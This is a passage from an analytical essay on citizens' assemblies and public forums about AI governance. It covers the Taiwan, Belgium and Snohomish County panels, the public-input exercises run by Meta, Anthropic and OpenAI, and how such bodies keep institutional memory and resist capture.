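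Drug regulation is also unusually orderly. NICE can anticipate much of its work because manufacturers send it suggestions and a national research body scans for new treatments. Each drug has a defined use, and the QALY lets NICE compare a cancer drug with a hip replacement. If the evidence is too weak, committees can limit a treatment to research. By contrast, a company can release a general-purpose AI model without applying to anyone, and its customers can then use it in ways that neither the company nor the regulator had foreseen. There is no common unit for comparing the harm from a bad medical answer with the harm from a successful cyberattack.

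Principles for AI may also become outdated faster. A patient's age means the same now as it did in 2003. Suppose, however, that citizens decide an AI tool needs only light checks if a person makes the final decision. Once the tool produces more cases in an hour than anyone can read, the rule still applies but no longer protects anybody. NICE went more than a decade without revising its 2008 principles. An AI regulator would need a way to notice when the facts behind a principle changed, and would need to bring citizens back each time.

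## Three one-off panels on AI: Taiwan, Belgium and Snohomish County

Several governments have asked people chosen by lottery about AI. Taiwan's digital ministry and Belgium's foreign ministry each did so in 2024, and the council of Snohomish County, just north of Seattle, backed an assembly in 2026. AI companies have paid for forums of their own, but a public authority supported these three and received the results. The Taiwanese group met for one afternoon and the other two for three weekends each, and all three then disbanded.

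### Taiwan: an online assembly on deepfake scams

In early 2024 fraudsters were using generative AI to make scam ads for Taiwanese social media. Many were deepfakes (fabricated images, video or voices of real people). Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, later said that a country with Taiwan's internet freedom could not simply censor the ads from above. The government instead sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers. Tang recalls that the message asked how people felt about this challenge to "information integrity" and what the country should do.

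Fewer than one in a hundred replied. Participedia, an online collection of case studies, counts 1,760 valid respondents, although Tang speaks of thousands of volunteers. On Saturday 23 March, 447 people joined online discussions in 44 groups of about ten. They met for two sessions in one afternoon, and 436 stayed to the end and completed surveys before and after. The afternoon was about an eighth of the four full days that DemocracyNext sets as a minimum. The design is closer to a deliberative poll, in which organisers measure how discussion changes the opinions of a sample, than to an assembly that drafts its own report.

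An AI system facilitated the tables but contributed no views. It could run 44 tables at once, which would otherwise have taken dozens of trained facilitators. Tang says participants had to convince the other nine people at their table before an idea could go further. This rule filters out ideas that one or two people at a table strongly dislike, and an afternoon leaves little time to win them over.

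Tang calls the 447 participants statistically the same as the wider population, matched on traits such as gender, occupation and place. But according to Participedia, 12 of the 44 groups, more than a quarter, consisted of digital practitioners, and the other 32 of general citizens. Seating the practitioners separately kept them from dominating the citizens' discussions. Still, any total that combines all 44 groups gives the practitioners' opinions much more weight than they have in the population.

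The ministry and Tang, its former head, also give different accounts of the results. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes a discussion of four subtopics on balancing self-regulation by large platforms with government oversight. In its announcement, the ministry reported that large platforms should manage and identify information and keep it secure, so that people could choose trustworthy platforms. Tang's account, in a transcript on SayIt, an archive of public conversations, is much sharper. It says participants discussed mandatory digital signatures, liability for investment scams, and slowing down connections to TikTok if it did not accept the liability rules. The ministry may well have toned down what citizens told it, and Tang may well remember best the ideas that later became policy.

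| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2024, on Tang's account | The ministry texts 200,000 numbers |
| 23 March 2024 | The 447 participants deliberate |
| Late April 2024 | The ministry plans a meeting with interested parties on how to evaluate AI systems |
| 20 May 2024 | A new government takes office and Tang leaves the ministry |
| 12 July 2024 | The legislature passes the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act |

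The July law requires large advertising platforms to check who their advertisers are and can make the platforms liable for victims' losses. It came less than four months after the assembly, but officials had almost certainly started on it before anyone sent a text message, because it also covers banks and phone companies. Taiwan had also already amended its securities law in 2023 to make platforms share responsibility for some fraudulent investment advertisements. The next step the ministry announced after the assembly was about evaluating AI systems, a different subject.

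The assembly probably helped most by giving the government political support. Ministers who wanted to impose costs on foreign platforms could point out that a random sample of the public had discussed the matter and wanted action. Comparing drafts could settle whether the assembly also changed the law's content. If a provision is missing from the drafts written before 23 March but appears in the bill that followed, the participants can reasonably claim credit for it.

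Tang also credits the rules with ending deepfake scams on Taiwanese social media by 2025. But *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, reports that losses from online scams fell by half in the first year of a wider, multi-agency anti-fraud campaign. The campaign also included AI tools that detect suspicious bank accounts, and a site where people could report scam advertisements, which helped the ministry remove more than 180,000 items. According to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Taiwan’s 2025 misinformation survey*, 75% of respondents had received suspicious investment messages. Such messages need not be deepfakes or appear on social media, so Tang's narrower claim could still be close to the truth. These figures don't separate the effect of the liability rules from that of the bank checks, and the assembly accounts for only part of the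 rules' effect.

### Belgium: 60 citizens and nine messages

Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union from January to June 2024. Its foreign ministry marked the occasion with a panel of 60 randomly chosen citizens, according to FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that worked on the panel, confirms that the 60 people met over three weekends. Agence Europe's *beEU 2024 citizen panel to make recommendations on future of artificial intelligence* (2024) announced the first for 24 and 25 February at the Egmont Palace in Brussels.

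FPS Foreign Affairs had convened one citizens' panel before, on European democracy in 2021. That panel, which had help from the G1000, whose organisers had worked on East Belgium's scheme, wrote 50 recommendations. The ministry says it chose AI for 2024 because the subject had recently become so prominent. The presidency calendar determined when the citizens met, rather than public demand or a pending decision.

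The Belgian panel condensed its conclusions into nine messages, which it presented on 25 May to politicians, companies and the King Baudouin Foundation, a Belgian charity. *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) reports that in the first message, the panel expected AI to transform jobs and wanted it to help people without replacing them, with individuals, companies and unions all adapting. The ministry describes the messages' common theme as a responsible and ambitious approach to AI that serves everyone's interests.

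Press Club Brussels drew attention to a gap between the citizens' concerns and the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. EU policy did not adequately address two of those concerns, AI's effect on the environment and AI-generated deepfakes. The act does require people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, so the panel's complaint about deepfakes was that the rules were insufficient, not absent.

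That complaint came too late to change the law. Negotiators had agreed on the text in December 2023, before the citizens first met, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May 2024, four days before the panel presented its results. A panel in the spring of 2023 could have reached the negotiators while they were still arguing. By May 2024 the citizens could influence only how officials applied the act or when they next revised it.

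Officials do not seem to have replied to the nine messages one by one. The panel was advising on EU policy, which Belgium could not decide alone, and a presidency mostly chairs other governments' negotiations. Belgium handed the presidency to Hungary on 1 July, five weeks after the presentation and a day after the consultancy's project ended. Nobody was responsible for checking a year later what had happened to the messages.

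Other assembly organisers did make use of the panel. In *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, Davies (2024) describes attending the launch on behalf of Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for a public say over data, because the group was exploring designs for a global citizens' assembly on AI. He noticed that many of the messages matched those of the People's Panel on AI, which his group had held in November 2023. This agreement suggests that the Belgian results were not peculiar to the 60 people in Brussels. But the panels met within a few months of each other, amid the same news about AI, so they do not show how long such opinions last.

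### Snohomish County: rules for a local government's own AI

Snohomish County has about 870,000 residents and is the largest US jurisdiction to have held a citizens' assembly. Its question was the most practical of the three, because the county council can itself decide how county departments use AI.

Accounts of what prompted the Snohomish County assembly conflict. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Sanford's *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (2026) partly credit a series by KNKX and Cascade PBS, another local broadcaster, on how officials in nearby cities had used ChatGPT to answer emails and draft policy. The series appeared in late August 2025, but HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) dates the council's 3–1 vote for the assembly to July. Either HeraldNet misdated the vote or the council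 chose AI as the subject before the series came out.

HeraldNet also reports that Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, had been looking for places to try assemblies. A centre run by two state universities suggested Nate Nehring and Jared Mead, a Republican and a Democrat on the council who had worked together on reducing political division. So the organisers started with a method and looked for a government to use it, which is the reverse of the usual order.

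| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The council votes for an assembly, according to HeraldNet |
| February 2026 | Invitations are due to go out |
| 2 May 2026 | The first of three weekends begins |
| 6–7 June 2026 | Members vote on their recommendations |
| 8 July 2026 | Members present their report to the council |

The organisers of the Snohomish County assembly posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services, to reach people without a permanent address. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and later publicity give the assembly's size as 40, while other reports give 29. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* explains that the organisers recruited 40 people, 32 came on the first day and 29 stayed to the end. Losing 11 of 40 people can upset the balance achieved by the lottery, especially if the people with the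 least free time leave. Members received $500 for about 40 hours, and five foundations paid for the process.

Members learned during the first weekend that the county already used AI, including Microsoft Copilot, licence-plate cameras and Cora, a tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask a caller. Some members were surprised, and one asked, with an expletive, why they were there at all. The county executive's office kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although Nehring had recommended sending staff from the IT department. Members therefore could not question the people who used the tools and knew which ones worked and which rules would be hard to follow.

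Companies had easier access. The speakers included a city councillor who also works for Dell, and Al Hleileh, who runs the public procurement company Civic Marketplace. Hleileh later praised the members' questions in Barrett and Greene's article, which Civic Marketplace supported. None of this is evidence that a company steered the result, and the university experts had no such ties to declare. But an organiser who excludes officials because they have an interest in the outcome should apply the same test to suppliers.

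Facilitators kept the discussion to the county's own use of AI. Jessica Rhodes, an elementary school behaviour specialist who opposed AI, wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres and complained that the facilitators were dismissive. She and a few others wrote their own list of proposals, and the organisers agreed to add it as an appendix.

On the last day, members voted anonymously by phone, and a proposal needed 80% support to pass. They approved 35 of more than 50, and the report listed many of the rest as having "broad support". Barrett and Greene report that members could watch the count in real time, which may have led some to join the emerging majority. Members voted unanimously that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. A proposal that AI should be a tool for employees and not a way to replace a whole department or type of job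 got 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 required.

Before the assembly began, the council promised to receive its proposals and respond, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. HeraldNet expected the response to explain which proposals the council would adopt, which it would not and why. The council has so far received the work warmly, and *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported on 13 July that it had formally recognised it. Mead had told Sanford that the council would probably not adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if his colleagues filed the report away. Mead and Nehring were due to discuss the lessons in November at New America's online event *Assembling in the Age of AI*. As of early December, six months after the vote, the council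 does not seem to have published a reasoned reply or turned the proposals into law.

The Snohomish County Council has moved much faster on data centres. On 24 June, less than three weeks after the assembly's final session, it passed *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026*, which stops all new applications for data centres of two megawatts or more outside the county's cities. The ordinance took effect the same day and lasts six months, until 24 December, unless the council renews it. It cites proposals for data centres in the region as a reason and does not mention the assembly. The facilitators had kept data centres at the edge of the assembly's discussion, and the 35 proposals within its remit were still waiting when the ordinance passed. The difference in speed is partly legal, since a pause needs only a finding of emergency, while permanent rules for dozens of tools need much more work.

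### Which recommendations still apply

| Panel | Questions that depend on what AI can do | Questions that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | How well people can recognise AI-made content; how platforms can identify it; how to evaluate AI systems | Who pays when a scam advertisement costs someone their savings; whether the people behind an advertisement must identify themselves; what to do about a platform that refuses the rules |
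| Belgium | How many jobs AI can do; how convincing deepfakes are; how much energy AI uses | Whether AI should help workers or replace them; who should help people adapt |
| Snohomish County | What error rate should stop the use of a tool; which tools count as high-risk; whether AI could handle emergency calls | Whether residents should know that they are dealing with AI; whether they can appeal to a person; what they can claim if the county leaks their data |

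Taiwan's liability rules have held up best. They apply to whoever places an advertisement and to the platform that carries it, so they cover today's almost perfect fakes as well as the crude ones of 2024. The ministry's other remedy, teaching the public to recognise AI-generated content, has become the least useful. In 2024 a careful viewer could sometimes spot a fake by its hands or lip movements. The better systems no longer make those mistakes, though checking who sent something still works.

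The Belgian message on work is still relevant, perhaps more so now that AI can complete whole tasks without help. It has lasted partly because it is general and obliges nobody in particular to do anything. In Snohomish, members voted on a proposal to turn the same idea into a rule for one employer, the county. Some worried about the county's budget, and Rhodes, though she opposed AI, said the county could not be expected to keep every employee while paying for a system that did their work. A clear majority supported the principle, but it fell just short of the threshold. The disagreement will grow as AI gets better, because the cost of keeping people in those jobs rises with every task a system can do.

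Snohomish's recommendations are only six months old, so few are likely to be out of date already. The rights to notice, to appeal and to legal recourse after a data leak should last. Members also agreed that the county should check by hand any automated result that harms a resident, and that rule will hold as long as there are enough staff. The rule requiring staff to disclose that they used AI to answer an email is weaker. The county already has Copilot, so AI may soon have some part in most messages, and residents would learn very little from a notice on every one.

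Members were right to hesitate over fixed numbers. One group proposed that the county stop using a system if an audit found an error rate above 15%, while others wanted about 5%. The right figure depends on the task and on how often employees make the same mistakes, and a limit that is generous for one year's systems could keep poor ones in use a year later. The audit proposal that Barrett and Greene quote ties the frequency of audits to each system's risk and sets no error rate. That is a better rule for changing technology, but someone has to reassess the risk every time a system changes.

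### Whether anyone can call the members back

None of the three processes seems to have included a plan to bring its members back. Taiwan's ministry collected opinions in one afternoon and took the next steps with officials and interested parties. It could repeat the exercise cheaply, since the software and the text service already exist, but a new minister would have to choose to do so. Belgium's panel was tied to the country's EU Council presidency, which comes around about once every 13 years and is not due again until the late 2030s.

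Snohomish's members did consider what would happen after they left. They proposed a "human oversight board" of independent technical experts, community members and county employees to classify each AI system by risk and decide how to audit it. Member Mhindra Lukka told KNKX that the board mattered because AI would raise issues the assembly had not had time to consider. Mehr Demokratie says the assembly also wanted regular reports and continued dialogue with citizens. Mead hopes the county will hold more assemblies, though he has not named a date or event that would start one.

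If the council creates the board, Snohomish will have a permanent body that can notice when a recommendation no longer fits the technology. As described so far, the board's members would not be chosen by lottery and would include employees of the county whose tools it has to judge. It would also have no power to reconvene the 29 people who wrote the rules or to call a new group. The council could fix that by letting the board summon a new assembly whenever a change in a system raises a question of values that the first group never discussed.

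## Public forums run by AI companies

An AI company that likes a public forum's advice can change its product directly, whereas a county council has to turn its assembly's advice into rules. Since 2022, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked large groups of people how their products should behave. Most of the evidence about these exercises comes from the companies and their research partners.

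### Meta's Community Forums

Meta first ran a pilot in 2022 on climate misinformation, with 257 people in five countries. It then worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on larger events that use the lab's method, Deliberative Polling. Participants fill in a questionnaire, study briefing materials, discuss ready-made proposals in small video groups, question experts and fill in the questionnaire again. Software manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet people and steps in when someone is abusive. A control group answers both questionnaires without taking part, which helps researchers separate the effect of the discussion from that of outside events.

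The first large forum, in December 2022, dealt with bullying in the metaverse, the shared virtual-reality worlds that Meta was building. Fourteen survey organisations recruited social media users in 32 countries, who spent a weekend considering 56 proposals. Meta counts 6,488 participants, while *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®* gives a figure of more than 6,300. Support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%, but support for removing spaces with repeated bullying reached only 43%. Meta credits the forum with a direct role in one new feature, "mute assist", which detects speech automatically in public virtual worlds.

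*Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* (Ovadya, 2023) reported that Meta had quietly released the results of its earlier experiment in June and had promised a similar process for generative AI. The generative AI forum ran on 28 and 29 October 2023. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,000 members of its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, which Meta had chosen. A third of them were interested, and 1,545 took part, about 39% of those invited. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) calls the sample highly representative. That seems too strong, because people choose to join YouGov's panels, and weighting by age, sex and education can't fully correct for who chooses to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

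At one forum, Meta asked what principles should guide how generative AI deals with users. The 38 proposals covered questions such as whether a chatbot should reveal that it is a bot, use a person's past conversations or take part in a romantic relationship. Meta held another forum in October 2024, in which 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for users.

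Two successors followed in November 2025. One was an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, which Meta joined alongside Cohere, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. It involved 503 people in India and the United States. Participants accepted agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial tasks without safeguards, such as approving the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports these findings but does not name a product that changed. In *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, the lab's associate director, Alice Siu, said more companies would join another forum in 2026.

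Meta brought together 319 Americans to discuss AI glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared their general views of AI with those of earlier participants.

| US participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| November 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% |

Each forum made people more favourable, but the starting figure fell by almost 12 points in two years. The forums recruited different people, which may explain part of the fall. Even so, the 2023 result would have been a poor guide to American opinion by the end of 2025.

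### Anthropic's test of publicly written principles

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution", a written set of principles. In 2023, it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tested what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because an earlier trial without that filter had produced poor data.

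Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. The average participant cast 34 votes, which probably took minutes, while Meta's participants gave a weekend. Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as having the AI report crimes.

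The researchers then looked for statements that people with different outlooks could accept. They sorted the voters into two groups by their voting patterns, estimated the chance that a random member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two figures to get its score. A statement with 95% support in one group and 90% in the other scores 0.86, while one with 100% and 60% scores 0.60, even though most people like it. The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.72 so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

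About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models scored almost the same in language and maths. The public model's answers matched Americans' political opinions less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion, which fits the public's request for an impartial assistant.

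The experiment showed that public input can change how a model behaves, but it used a research model, and the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles. The experiment also did not change who writes the rules for Claude. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, and Landemore objects that a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a few outside experts but not from the public.

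### OpenAI's ten teams

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) announced ten $100,000 grants for outside teams to test a democratic process for deciding what rules AI should follow, within the law. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of employees and outside experts chose ten. The teams presented their work that September, and OpenAI reported on it in January 2024. Landemore advised the programme.

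The teams used different questions and samples. One built a chatbot that turned people's reactions to scenarios into "value cards", which participants could then review. Another held expert workshops on particular cases. The Collective Dialogues team produced guidelines for AI assistants, on topics including vaccine information, that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

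OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found that opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which is a reason for caution about Meta's samples too. On average, 85% of participants in the Collective Dialogues sessions backed a clause that policies should be updated as new issues arose and AI's capabilities evolved.

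OpenAI promised a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI then compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. They differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

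OpenAI staff turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI said the next Model Spec would include the adopted changes, so these participants influenced the rules for a real product, whereas the Americans in Anthropic's experiment had shaped a test model.

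### Asking many people and letting them argue

These exercises are easy to confuse because they all involve many people and are called "public". In a consultation, an organiser collects views that people hold or form on their own, whereas in a deliberation people give one another reasons and hear the replies before they decide.

| Exercise | People | What each person did | Could they reply to one another? |
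|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forums, 2022–2025 | 257 to 6,488 per forum | Discussed proposals in small groups and questioned experts | Yes |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 | Voted on statements and could add some | Only by voting or adding a statement |
| OpenAI's Model Spec study, 2025 | About 1,000 | Ranked AI answers | No |
| Anthropic's interviews, December 2025 | 80,508 | Talked to an AI interviewer | No |
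| Anthropic's survey, November–December 2025 | 51,993 | Filled in a questionnaire | No |

According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, 80,508 people gave interviews within seven days, in 159 countries and 70 languages. An AI interviewer can ask someone who fears losing a job what that would mean for their family, which an ordinary questionnaire can't. But that person never hears from someone whose illness AI helped to diagnose, and neither has to consider what rule would be fair to both. Everyone interviewed was also a Claude user. Anthropic's survey did reach people who don't use AI, and Anthropic (2026) plans to repeat it regularly.

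The forum on AI glasses gives some idea of what discussion adds. Opposition to glasses that record unprompted rose from 55% to 73%. Many participants worried about bystanders who had not agreed to be filmed, but they were open to an exception for disabled people who need the glasses to interpret their surroundings. People who only rank products for themselves have less reason to think about either group. Some of the change came from people making up their minds, since "don't know" answers fell from 13% to 4%. But after the event, only 13% could identify the kind of data that language models use, barely more than before.

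### What the sponsor controls

Meta wrote in *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) that it "chose to focus on conduct in closed virtual spaces" so that participants could advise on products such as Horizon Worlds, its virtual-reality platform. It has since chosen similar questions. Participants in its forum on AI glasses could say who should control the camera, but Meta did not ask them whether it should sell the glasses at all. They could only rate proposals already on the list, whereas an East Belgian assembly writes its own. In Anthropic's experiment, people could add statements, but the researchers decided which were in scope and how many to keep.

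The companies also paid for these exercises, and they decide whether to hold another. A sponsor can gain from a forum even if it ignores the participants' advice. Opinions of AI improved in all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, by between 1 and 12 points. The share of Americans in the 2023 forum who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the two questionnaires. Neither change proves that the briefing was slanted, since people may reasonably think better of a tool once they understand it. A public authority could test for slant by running the same forum with its own briefing and comparing the results.

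Meta's partnership with Stanford limits what the company can do. An advisory committee vets the briefing materials, and the lab publishes the results, including unwelcome ones. Only 24% of the AI glasses participants thought companies should decide how people use the glasses in public, and 20% felt that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence their group. OpenAI and Anthropic's researchers also released their data. Publication makes it hard for a company to misreport what people said, but doesn't require it to act on the results. If Meta began selling glasses that record unprompted, it would have no duty to explain its decision to the 73% who opposed them.

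In Anthropic's own survey, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution. The federal government got 20% and independent experts 43%. A forum that a company controls entirely is unlikely to reassure the other 85%.

### The companies' case and Landemore's demand

Companies can still do things that a parliament can't. They already have a channel to their users, which Landemore puts at roughly a billion people a month for Meta AI, and they can collect answers in days. They can also change a product without waiting for a law, as Meta did when it added mute assist after the metaverse forum. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) adds that Meta publishes its results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. Broxmeyer was Meta's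 governance director, but the claim is fair because few governments have asked people in Nigeria or Turkey how an AI agent should behave.

Landemore wants Meta to repeat its AI forums at the scale of its user base and make them "a standing global institution", as part of a three-tier plan that ends in a global citizens' assembly. The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped run the 2023 forum, reports that participants also wanted technology companies to keep holding such events. A Meta manager told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real", and Meta held at least one forum every year from 2022 to 2025.

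Those forums have covered less of the world over time. The 2022 event reached 32 countries, the next two reached four and five, and the Industry-Wide Forum reached two. The average sample per country was about 200 people in 2022 and 250 in the Industry-Wide Forum, so the results for any one country are no weaker. But global reach is the main thing Meta can offer that a government can't, and no rule stops the company from cutting it further. To make the forums a standing institution, Meta would have to accept a fixed schedule, let outsiders propose questions, and respond publicly to each result.

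In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic asked the public to send in questions about AI and promised to report what it was doing about them and where it fell short. This promise covers questions from individuals, not the conclusions of a group that has discussed them.

Meta already has a standing body, the Oversight Board, which has reviewed the company's decisions about individual posts since 2020. Its members are appointed lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians, so they are less likely than a random sample to resemble Meta's users. But the board has permanent staff and funding from a separate trust, and users can bring cases to it. Its rulings on particular posts bind Meta, which must also reply to its policy recommendations but can refuse them. Even so, Platformer, a newsletter on the technology industry, judged after five years that few people were happy with the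 result. Community Forum participants have none of the board's powers. Meta could give them separate funding and a right to a reply without changing how Stanford runs the discussions.

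## Institutional memory and capture across the cases

A citizens' body can keep what it has learned in four ways: through its members, its staff, its documents, and formal duties that bind officials after the members leave. East Belgium uses all four, while Meta's forums use only staff and documents, since the company and Stanford's lab run each forum and publish the results.

| Body | Members | Staff | Documents | Formal duties |
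|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Belgium | A council of former assembly members with overlapping terms | A permanent secretary | Reports on follow-up and a recommendation tracker | A decree requires reasoned answers and a later progress session |
| Paris assembly | No overlap; former members can attend a forum for three years | A city department | Progress reports on each measure | A promised right to follow-up |
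| Brussels committees | The 15 politicians, while they keep their seats | Parliament's staff | Committee reports | Parliament must report back within nine months |
| French climate convention | A members' association | CESE staff, who also hosted later conventions | The 149 proposals | None after February 2021 |
| NICE council | Overlapping three-year terms, until 2015 | NICE's project staff | *Social value judgements* | None |
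| Taiwan and Belgium, 2024 | None | Ministry officials | Published results | None |
| Snohomish County | None | Outside organisers | A report with 35 proposals | A promise to respond |
| Meta's forums | None | Meta and Stanford's lab | Published results | None |

The knowledge differs from column to column. Members know why their group dropped an idea, which seldom appears in the final report. Staff know which briefings confused people and which officials answer their letters. A formal duty contains no knowledge, but it makes an official open the documents again. NICE had no such duty and didn't revise its 2008 principles until it replaced them in 2020. Even East Belgium's 2019 decree doesn't require a new assembly to read earlier recommendations, such as the first proposal on school smartphones.

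Other organisers have looked for ways to bring members back. Smith and Owen, in *Rotation, task definition and an increased membership*, note that former members also set the agenda in the Brussels region's permanent climate assembly, which is separate from the parliament's committees. The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaidis, who wants a permanent citizens' assembly for the European Union, mentions in *Representing European citizens* a proposal from fellow campaigners to recruit some members from a pool of "veteran citizens" who have sat in earlier assemblies. A one-off assembly could also do this if someone had kept the names of earlier members.

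Assembly reports on AI need to record what the members believed the technology could do, which most assembly reports leave out. Suppose an assembly allows an AI system to handle benefit claims as long as an official checks each decision. If its report also records that an official could check 40 decisions a day and that the system produced 30, someone reading it three years later can see whether the condition still makes sense. Without those two numbers, the reader can't tell whether the members would still support the rule.

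### What a council of 24 can remember

If a 24-seat council replaces its longest-serving third after each cycle, a rule close to East Belgium's amended one, it will eventually begin every cycle with eight new members, eight who have served one cycle and eight who have served two.

| Members | Earlier cycles they have seen | Cycles left to serve, counting this one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 |
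| 8 | 2 | 1 |

Sixteen of the 24 council members have served before, so newcomers always have someone to ask. But the council loses half its accumulated experience every cycle. When a cycle ends, the members have served 48 cycles between them (8 × 1 + 8 × 2 + 8 × 3), and the eight who leave account for 24 of those. If a question returns after three cycles, nobody on the council will have been serving the last time, although some members may have sat in the assembly that discussed it.

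The limit also affects follow-up. East Belgium's parliament closed the file on the sixth assembly 24 months after the council chose the topic. With one cycle a year, the eight senior members would have left a year before such a file closed, and the middle eight would be leaving at about the time of the vote. Only the eight newest could count on seeing a question through.

In a series of one-off assemblies with a permanent secretariat, all the members start with no experience, but a secretary who stays for eight years may have worked on eight assemblies. Anna Stuers, East Belgium's secretary, had been in post for all seven of the region's assemblies by March 2026, far longer than any council member could serve. This memory is deep, but it depends on one person and can be lost with a single resignation. It is also hard to check. If a secretary tells a new assembly that an expert has always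 been reliable, none of its members can disagree from experience, whereas up to 16 members of a 24-person council might. That is a modest safeguard, given that East Belgium's council had accepted every list of experts that its secretariat drew up.

### Where influence can enter

A lottery prevents an interested party from choosing friendly members in advance. Suppose a company employs 1% of a region's residents. An assembly of 30 people drawn purely at random would include 0.3 of its employees on average, and the chance of three or more being selected is about one in 300. The company can't spend money to improve those odds, as it could to help a candidate win an election.

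The company could still encourage its employees to volunteer. Organisers draw the final members from the people who accept an invitation, and few do. If employees were ten times as likely as other residents to accept, they would make up about 9% of the volunteers, and the company could expect nearly three of the 30 seats. Quotas for age or education would not correct this, because organisers do not usually balance members by employer. When a proposal needs 80% support, three votes can be enough to block it. In Snohomish County, the proposal against replacing whole types of job with AI probably failed by one vote. Organisers can ask about conflicts of interest before the second draw, as NICE did when it turned away people who worked in the healthcare industries.

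The lottery's balance also weakens as members leave. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined dropout in three US and 22 Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. Their method uses records from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of leaving, then picks the reserves who would best fill the expected gaps. On data from real assemblies, it kept the groups more representative than current practice did, with fewer reserves. An organiser who starts afresh each time lacks these records and has to guess who will leave.

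A sponsor gains the most influence for the least effort by controlling the question, because this requires no contact with the members. NICE did not ask its council whether to pool patients' records, and Meta did not ask whether it should sell AI glasses. East Belgium's council writes its own questions, although the parliament's steering body now plays a larger part in proposing topics.

Capture can also occur through the choice of evidence, and members often have little way of noticing what was left out. The French convention's governing committee chose most speakers at its own discretion. Drawing experts at random from a database would prevent a committee from favoring people it knows, but someone would still have to compile the database. On AI, many of the people who know a system best work for the company that built it, so even a random draw could select many company employees.

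Facilitators influence which ideas survive small-group discussions, but the record shows little of that influence. East Belgium's scheme replaced a facilitator after complaints that he was steering members. Taiwan used AI software to facilitate all 44 tables. Software treats tables more consistently than 44 human facilitators would, but any bias in it would have affected every table, so participants could not have detected it by comparing their discussion with another table's.

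Once members have been chosen, a company can approach them directly, but researchers and journalists have reported few cases of this. In France, the aircraft engine maker Safran invited convention members to a factory only after they had voted. *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024), a post on the pro-sortition blog Equality by Lot, suggests secret ballots because a briber can't check how a member voted. It adds that lobbyists could still reward members who spoke in their favor in public debates. Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, are wary of secrecy in a permanent chamber because it also stops members from holding one another to account. A secret ballot seems the better choice for a group that meets for a few weekends, since its members have no voting record to defend.

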